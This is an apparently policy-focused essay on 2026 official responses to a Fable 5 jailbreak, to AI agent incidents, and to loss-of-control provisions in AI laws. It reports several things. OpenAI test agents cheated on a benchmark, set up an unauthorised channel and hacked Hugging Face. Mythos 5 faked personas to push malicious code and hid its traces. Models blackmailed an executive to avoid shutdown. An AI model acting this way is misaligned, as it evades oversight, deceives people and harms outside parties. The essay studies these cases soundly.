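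Government officials described something much worse, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability, according to Fox Business. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's view that a bypass is almost certainly serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. He noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

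The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic's tests measured what the researchers had got out of the model, whereas officials also worried about what the next person might get out of it. *The Once and Future Fable 3* compares this second worry to a bear that has left its cage and eaten two flowers. It has done no harm yet, but it could if it is loose. Mowshowitz doesn't believe the bear was loose, and proposes a test using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. One group would attack the software with Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and another would use the weaker models. If the first group did no better, that would show the jailbreak had given them no advantage.

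Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used the flaws described in Amazon's report, so they don't directly answer Mowshowitz's question. The government's case is weaker still, because officials called the jailbreak dangerous without publishing evidence others could check. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the body to which Kessler attributed the government's assessments, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

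### Did a viral jailbreak play any part?

Fable 5 also had a viral jailbreak. Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who regularly breaks new models within hours, announced on X that he had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The screenshots were public and covered far more subjects than Amazon's report.

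Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said that getting past the model's refusals did not disable the separate systems that block the most dangerous requests.

The same model had a public jailbreak claim and a private one in the same week, and the private one led to the order. This is close to a direct comparison of the two routes by which a jailbreak might reach officials. None of the officials quoted by Axios, Fox Business, Cai and Haslett or Herrera and Nolan mentions Pliny. Sacks cited a trusted partner, White House officials cited Amazon, and Kessler cited the government's own evaluation. Pliny's post may have prompted someone in the White House to ask Amazon for its opinion, but nobody involved has described this, and the NSA was already worried before Pliny had anything to post about.

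Officials had good reason to trust Amazon's report more than a screenshot. Amazon employs its own security researchers, and it had little to gain from a false alarm about a company in which it had invested billions of dollars. The case therefore suggests that a private report from a credible company can start a response within a day, but it is poor evidence for the effect of *viral* jailbreaks.

It's less clear how much of that response was due to the jailbreak and how much to fear of what Mythos could do. The universal jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5 in April was a broader kind of failure than Anthropic admits for Fable 5. Yet the US government did not respond to it with export controls, which it first used to restrict an AI model in June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group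 of vetted partners at the government's request. They mention no jailbreak of that model.

So a serious jailbreak of a less capable model led to no such order, while the government restricted a new frontier model even though no jailbreak had been reported. Both cases fit what an administration official told Axios, which was that other models then on the market were not national security threats because they fell below Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release. The GPT-5.6 comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had by then seen what happened to Anthropic.

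The order's scope also suggests that officials feared the underlying model. It covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer to begin with. A jailbreak of Fable 5, the public version, is no reason to take Mythos 5, the restricted version, away from approved users. The quarrel over which foreign companies were using the model may also have played a part. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House also suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Verge that traced the suspicion to an unrelated incident some weeks earlier.

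The jailbreak probably did determine the timing of the shutdown. Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 release several times, and by its account nobody objected. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This resembles Kingdon's open window quite closely, because the NSA already had its remedy and the jailbreak gave it an occasion to pursue it.

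### What Anthropic had to do to get the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. By the following Tuesday the talks had stalled, and officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think are impossible to build. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

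The technical condition was narrow. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted something like this, writing that the weakness could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

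The other conditions concerned Anthropic's relationship with the government. Thomas and colleagues, who saw Lutnick's second letter, report that the company agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. According to DW, it also had to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he justified withdrawing the requirement by citing the "diversion risks" that the models now presented. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it.

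All of these terms that concern the jailbreak itself are about hostile users. This is the clearest support for the claim in the June case, since officials learned that a safeguard had failed and treated the failure as a matter of who could reach a dangerous tool. Nothing the two sides published suggests that anyone asked why training and filtering had not produced the behaviour Anthropic wanted, or whether the same methods would fail in other ways.

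Anthropic had also raised loss of control, however. On June 10, two days before the order, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing in four areas. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists them as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government acted on the first. It's hard to blame the jailbreak for that, because officials already feared cyberattacks most from Mythos. On June 30, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. It did not limit that testing to hacking, so the tests could also cover the other three areas.

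### Ranking jailbreaks by what an attacker gains

Both sides had discovered that they had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5's return, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 for informative findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

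Assessors give a jailbreak a score on each of four axes and add the scores up to find its level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or that makes experts much faster.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
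- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find and that they kept confidential gets none.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if nobody can repair the weakness soon, for example. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would seem to be CJS-0, since weaker public models could do the same things. An assessor who shared the government's fears would ask what else the technique might unlock and could assign a higher level. The scale would have given the two sides common terms in June, but they would still have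 had to agree on the facts.

The ranking that CNAS proposed on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, overlaps with Anthropic's a good deal.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the new ability or information is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request or attack it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily someone can turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
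| Whether it lasts through long conversations and tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| How easily other people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS focuses more on what the government should do. It wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead, and to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing the jailbreaks and testing them on other companies' models. Officials would then match the response to the risk, from fixing a single weakness, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. In June, officials had gone almost straight to cutting off public access.

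Every axis in both proposals measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. One of Anthropic's examples imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time no other tool could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model behaves the same way.

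That is a sensible way to decide which weakness to repair first, and Anthropic presents the scale as a tool for cybersecurity, not as a measure of AI risk in general. But it would put a jailbreak that exposed a deep failure of training in the lowest category if the output was useless to hackers. An official who relied on the scale alone would learn a good deal about attackers but nothing about misalignment. Assessing that would require measuring other things, such as how far the model's behaviour departed from what its developer intended and whether it would do the same without anyone pushing it.

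## Do incidents of AI agents acting on their own draw attention to loss of control?

If vivid jailbreaks make officials worry about misuse, a vivid case of misalignment should make them worry about misalignment. The Sydney chatbot didn't have that effect on senators in 2023, but it had only said strange things. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems and tried to deceive real people without being told to do either. About ten weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI".

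Anthropic had already produced an example in 2025, when it gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. Nobody had suggested blackmail to them, but Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid being shut down. A sceptic could therefore blame the scenario, though that objection is weaker for incidents with real victims.

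### Two incidents in one month

The larger incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access, and the agents were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet through it, and searched for the answers to the test. Their search led them into Hugging Face's systems. Some agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

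Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The agents did all this to get a better score on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but many kept going because they wrongly assumed that the grader also checked how they had got them. The extra days of hacking did not raise their scores.

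Several details of the incident count against Alan Woodward's view that the agent merely did what it was asked. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over the same problem until a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that the agents' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. It attributed this to agents cheating to get higher scores, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and tending to adopt one another's goals.

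OpenAI's first disclosure, on July 21, presented the attack mainly as a matter of hacking ability. It called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and mentioned alignment only in passing (OpenAI, 2026). The company's August 26 report called the incident a "warning shot" and gave misalignment, a failure to make models behave as intended, as a main part of the explanation.

The second incident happened in late July at a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), during tests of models' hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

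AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond the limits of the test in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. AISI's choices contributed, because it had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had specifically told it not to deceive outsiders. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

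AISI's researchers replayed the scenario to test whether Mythos 5 had taken it for a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but that its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. In its summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) treated alignment failures as a contributing cause. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test and that its actions had affected real people and organisations.

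Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the same excuse is stronger. Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people regained control without great difficulty once they noticed. AISI terminated its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI took much longer to notice. One of its teams saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not learn at the time what this meant.

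AISI drew the lesson that harm may come from capable agents taking unintended action as well as from people deliberately misusing models, which contradicts the misuse-centred view. Yet its advice to businesses was ordinary cybersecurity, such as taking care with outside code and signing up for official warnings. That advice makes sense because a business cannot retrain somebody else's model, so officials who recommend cybersecurity measures have not necessarily mistaken misalignment for misuse.

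### Congress responds

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called early on for a congressional investigation, after reports that the agents had got into a second company's environment. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and had received a reply by August 31. An article on Representative Lieu's office website called for a kill switch and pointed out that a person who did the same thing would have committed a felony.

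Others were slower to react. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained the week after OpenAI's disclosure that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Senator Hawley opened his investigation with a letter dated September 9, 50 days after the disclosure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Hawley said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the investigation.

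Senator Blumenthal, who in 2023 had taken a warning about superhuman AI to be about jobs, wrote to OpenAI on the same day. He described agents that coordinated to avoid detection and left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). All seven of his questions were about agents escaping control or how OpenAI monitored, investigated and disclosed what they did, and none were about malicious users. In one, he asked why the company had released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, when it knew the model was harder to monitor.

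Blumenthal had started to take superhuman AI more seriously later in 2023, before the attack. But the attack gave him specific things to ask about, which general warnings had not.

Other members of Congress saw the incident as both a security failure and a control problem. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained of "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Casar also became the House sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligent AI, so he, at least, could blame bad security and still fear loss of control.

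### Misalignment in the testimony, liability in the bill

The full title of the September 30 hearing was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", and the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses. Three of them, Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, run organisations that study advanced AI and its dangers. The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos. Misalignment was bound to come up with that panel, just as terrorism was bound to come up at the April session because a counterterrorism centre ran it.

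The most direct testimony came from Kokotajlo (2026), who told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones people give them, and sometimes hide it. He said this would become harder to detect because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and their growing skill at hacking could help them cover up evidence. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, after which people would depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing.

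Hobbhahn said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had seen reasoning of this kind in an OpenAI model the year before, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor it.

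The discussion also covered risks other than AI systems acting on their own. Gaudette described a human attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker towards the control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had replaced its default passwords. Senator Ashley Moody raised AI-powered fraud and harm to children, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

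China came up more often than either of those subjects. Together, Liu, Roll Call and the IAPP reported remarks by eight senators, four of whom discussed China. Gary Peters, Joni Ernst and Rick Scott worried about falling behind it, while Gallego doubted that its government, which restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. If anything limited what these senators were willing to do about misalignment, it was more likely rivalry with China than fear of jailbreaks.

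The proposals can be sorted by the problem they mainly address.

| Proposal | Who made it | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers with employee-level access during development | Hobbhahn | Misalignment |
| Keeping models' reasoning readable | Hobbhahn | Misalignment |
| Monitoring during training, testing and use | Hobbhahn | Misalignment |
| Disclosure of incident logs and of computing power spent on alignment | Kokotajlo | Misalignment |
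| Less computing power for automating AI research | Kokotajlo | Loss of control |
| A federal programme to test advanced AI | Blumenthal | Misuse, loss of control and wider social harms |
| Liability for reckless design or deployment | Hawley | Damage from any cause |
| Strict liability, and a right to sue over hacking by agents | Ohm | Damage from any cause |
| Better sharing of threat information | Gaudette | Cyber defence |

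Five of the nine proposals are directly about misalignment or loss of control, two are about liability and one is about cyber defence. The count is rough because it doesn't reflect how long anyone spent on each idea, or whether a witness or a senator proposed it. Only senators can introduce bills, and all five proposals about misalignment or loss of control came from witnesses.

Blumenthal urged support for a bill by Hawley, which he co-sponsors. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents. Roll Call reports that these could include loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, and damage to civil liberties, competition or jobs. Blumenthal had already promoted the bill in his September 9 letter, so the hearing did not prompt it.

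Hawley put more effort into liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. He called the agents "a product" and summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". A year earlier, he had also blamed the companies when chatbots harmed children. With Senator Chris Murphy, he planned an AI Agent Accountability Act that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other people's systems. It would also cover users who deploy agents recklessly or to commit crimes.

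Such a law would fill a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Ohm explained that hacking laws often require proof of intent, because legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. If an agent attacks a system without anyone wanting it to, there may be no person with the necessary intent. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology tested existing law by suing OpenAI under California's computer-access statute. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

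Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent misaligned agents from doing damage, while leaving the method up to them. It works only if someone notices the damage and traces it to a company that can pay. Kokotajlo was most worried about agents that hide what they are doing, and after a full loss of control it might be impossible to sue. Hawley's bill therefore responds to a case of misalignment, but it mainly addresses the kind that causes ordinary, visible injuries.

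### A voluntary accord and a proposed ban

The day before the hearing, President Trump met leaders of the AI industry at the White House, and six companies signed a safety accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it left room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says more bluntly that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

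In the passage Roll Call quotes, the companies accept responsibility for developing their technology "safely and in a way that builds trust". Those words could cover a hacker who steals a model, an agent that leaves its test environment, or a chatbot that insults customers. An auditor might likewise check only who has access to a model, or might also look for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. What auditors check will depend largely on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

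The administration had been much tougher in June, when it responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with an order that took two models offline. This contrast fits the claim that officials take misuse more seriously than misalignment, but the cases differ in other ways. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had already locked away, so the government had no product to withdraw. Officials also distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

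At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same week that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders argued that AI leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is "escaping their control". Content filters and user checks would not address that concern, because the danger comes from the system, whoever is using it.

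The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems because it would also outlaw models with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Kokotajlo described a similar danger to the Senate.

### Was it the incidents or the warnings?

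Hawley's letter to OpenAI came one day after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was resigning from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked the investigation to the alarm that followed Coxon's announcement. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. The Associated Press thought lawmakers were reacting to Coxon as well as to the attack on Hugging Face.

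Coxon's resignation cannot explain all of the attention from lawmakers, because Casar's first letter and OpenAI's August 31 reply came before it. Blumenthal never mentions Coxon in his letter, and his evidence is about the agents, including the German website and press reports that OpenAI had limited the outside investigation. Hawley could also cite new findings, which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published only two weeks earlier. The incident largely determined what the senators asked about, though the resignation may have determined when they acted.

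Warnings from company leaders are harder to separate from the incidents, because some of the warnings were about the incidents. OpenAI told the world to treat the attack as a warning shot. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* discussed the findings together with the industry's calls for a slowdown, and suggested that people should perhaps listen. A chief executive's warning that AI might escape human control is easier to believe after agents have escaped from a test. Sanders relied on such warnings when he announced his bill.

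Rising capabilities could explain both the incidents and the alarm. Weaker agents would not have got into Hugging Face, and officials had reason to worry about stronger ones even if they had stayed within their set limits. In April, three months before the attack, Representative Crane asked whether humanity was engineering its own destruction. For people like Crane, the attack probably worked like one of Kingdon's symbols, giving them an example of something they already feared.

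Steady coverage may have mattered more than the first shock, as agenda-setting theory would predict. *Rogue AI!* (Jones, 2026), an illustrated account of the hearing, links to stories about the attack from outlets as different as Vox, Fox News and the Daily Wire. News also kept coming every few weeks: OpenAI's disclosure in July, AISI's incident in early August, the technical reports at the end of that month, and the German website in September. A lack of steady coverage may also explain why Sydney had so little effect on Congress, since the chatbot had no corporate victim and no series of official investigations to keep it in the news.

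The timing suggests that jailbreaks do not keep misalignment off the agenda for long. Officials were preoccupied with hackers and foreign spies in June, but in September senators from both parties were asking about agents that evade human control. The senators might have asked sooner, or done more, without June's strong focus on misuse, but that focus did not stop them from taking up misalignment once they had a clear example.

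But the incident was also a cyberattack, so it is hard to tell whether senators were responding to the agents' disobedience or to the break-in. A better test would be a misaligned system that did serious harm without hacking anything. The closest case so far is the chatbots that flattered vulnerable users, and Congress treated those mostly as a danger to children.

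## Do laws and official documents leave out loss of control?

Most of the main official documents on advanced AI since 2025 cover loss of control. The European Union, California and New York had included it in their rules before April 2026, when House members watched altered models being used. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal included it in a bill ten months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

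But a document can name a risk without requiring any action on it. If officials see AI safety mainly as a misuse problem, their documents might set tests and deadlines for misuse but only define loss of control.

| Document | Risks it names | Duties attached to them | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | The same for all four: test, set limits, add safeguards, report | Safeguards must withstand them |
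| California's SB 53 (2025) | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | The same for all: publish a safety framework, assess, report incidents | Not in its definitions or duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | The same as California | Nearly the same, with faster reporting | Not mentioned |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, and harm to infrastructure, liberties, competition and jobs | Developers must take part in federal testing | Tests must match real techniques |
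| US AI Action Plan (2025) | National security and biological risks, poor control of AI systems | Evaluations and research by government | Research on resistance to attack |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Classified tests, voluntary early access, prosecutions | Not mentioned |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Malicious use, and malfunctions including loss of control | None, because it is a scientific review | Resistance to malicious users, under robustness |

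### Duties that cover both risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. They can follow the Code of Practice or choose another way to do this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The experts who led the drafting expected them to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

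The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, lists four risks that every company must examine. One is loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company has the same duties for each of the four. It must write scenarios of how the harm might come about, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and define measurable tiers of risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead with the model.

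The Code mentions jailbreaking twice, both times as something safeguards have to withstand. Its examples of safeguards include filters and training a model to refuse, which mainly address misuse, and defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards, which address misalignment. Jailbreaks are therefore one test among many in the Code and do not define the problem.

Loss of control still gets weaker treatment in one respect. Companies must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, but including how it tends to behave is optional. Ability is the main concern with weapons, because a malicious user supplies the intent, but loss of control depends just as much on the model's own tendencies. A company could set its tiers by whether a model can evade oversight, without saying how likely the model is to try.

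Other parts of the Code partly make up for this. Companies must guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. They must also tell regulators how they intend each model to behave, which gives regulators a standard for recognising misalignment. Some of the security rules can also defend against loss of control, even though they look like ordinary cybersecurity. They treat a model as a possible insider threat and recommend isolating it so that it cannot copy itself out.

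California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to contribute in one of three ways:

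- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

Only the first of these is clearly misuse. The second could start with a criminal who releases an agent or with an agent that nobody told to attack, but it would not cover a hacker who directs a model step by step. The law also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which would rule out much of what viral jailbreaks produce. Legislators who were thinking mainly of jailbreaks would probably have set different limits.

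Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they recognise dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They also have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They normally send the state a summary of these assessments every three months. The duty to assess internal models is especially relevant to loss of control, since members of the public can't jailbreak a model that only its developer can use.

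New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same three-part definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. A large developer that breaks the rules could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

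The reporting deadlines in all three sets of rules depend mostly on the harm, not on whether a person or a model caused it. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The five-day rule specifically includes a model copying out its own weights. California allows 15 days for what it calls a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. Both states require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

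### Would the incidents of 2026 have counted?

Under California and New York law, an event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, as long as it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

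The Fable 5 jailbreak would not have met the definition, because Amazon's researchers directed the model and nobody reported any injury. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, assuming the models involved were large enough for the law to apply. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and its agents communicated over a channel they were not supposed to have. Lawyers would have to judge whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires, and whether the danger of a catastrophe materially increased.

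Under the two states' rules, a misaligned agent is a more serious matter than a harmless jailbreak, but in practice the jailbreak brought the harsher response, through export law. The wording of AI laws therefore only partly predicts which risks a government will act on.

Equal duties for misuse and loss of control may also be applied unequally if nobody agrees on what loss of control is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, found that policymakers still lacked a definition they could act on. For example, the EU Code doesn't require loss of control to be irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation from which it is very hard or impossible to recover. An incident that people could readily recover from might therefore count as loss of control under the Code but not under the report's definition.

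To reduce the confusion, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Hugging Face attack seems to be a deviation. They advise limiting where companies use AI systems, what tools the systems have and what the systems are allowed to do. They chose these limits because researchers do not yet understand well how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. That is also one reason a regulator would find it harder to write a test for loss of control than for help with a weapon.

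### Where the tests are mostly for misuse

The gap between naming loss of control as a risk and acting on it is wider in American federal policy. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers of large models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model. Breaking this rule would cost a developer at least $1 million a day. The programme would start within 90 days, produce a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and expire after seven years.

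The bill defines loss of control in seven ways, including pursuing goals that people did not intend and subverting attempts to shut a system down. It separately defines scheming as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities. The department would have to estimate how likely such incidents are. But the bill's specific instructions on how testers should attack a model cover only misuse. The tests must "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", and the red teams must be as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. The bill gives no similar instructions for catching a model that schemes.

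The bill's definition of loss of control is also broad enough to include jailbreaks. One of its seven parts covers any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that a user tricks into explaining how to make a bomb has broken its developer's rules. The bill would therefore classify a case of misuse as loss of control, which is the opposite of what we would expect if viral jailbreaks led policymakers to treat AI risk mainly as misuse. Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage false alarms. If jailbreaks were counted as loss-of-control incidents, it might be harder to notice the few incidents in which a system really escaped control.

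The bill has not become law. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is in force, and it is almost entirely about cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

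The order mentions neither loss of control nor jailbreaks. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers would not qualify for early government testing. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. This directive applies only when there is a person to prosecute, a gap Ohm also pointed out in existing hacking laws.

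A national security memorandum that Trump issued three days later discusses control, but mostly the risk that suppliers or enemies will have too much power over an AI system, rather than the risk that the system will have too much independence. Just Security quotes a provision to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum also calls for an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which relates more closely to how much humans should leave to machines.

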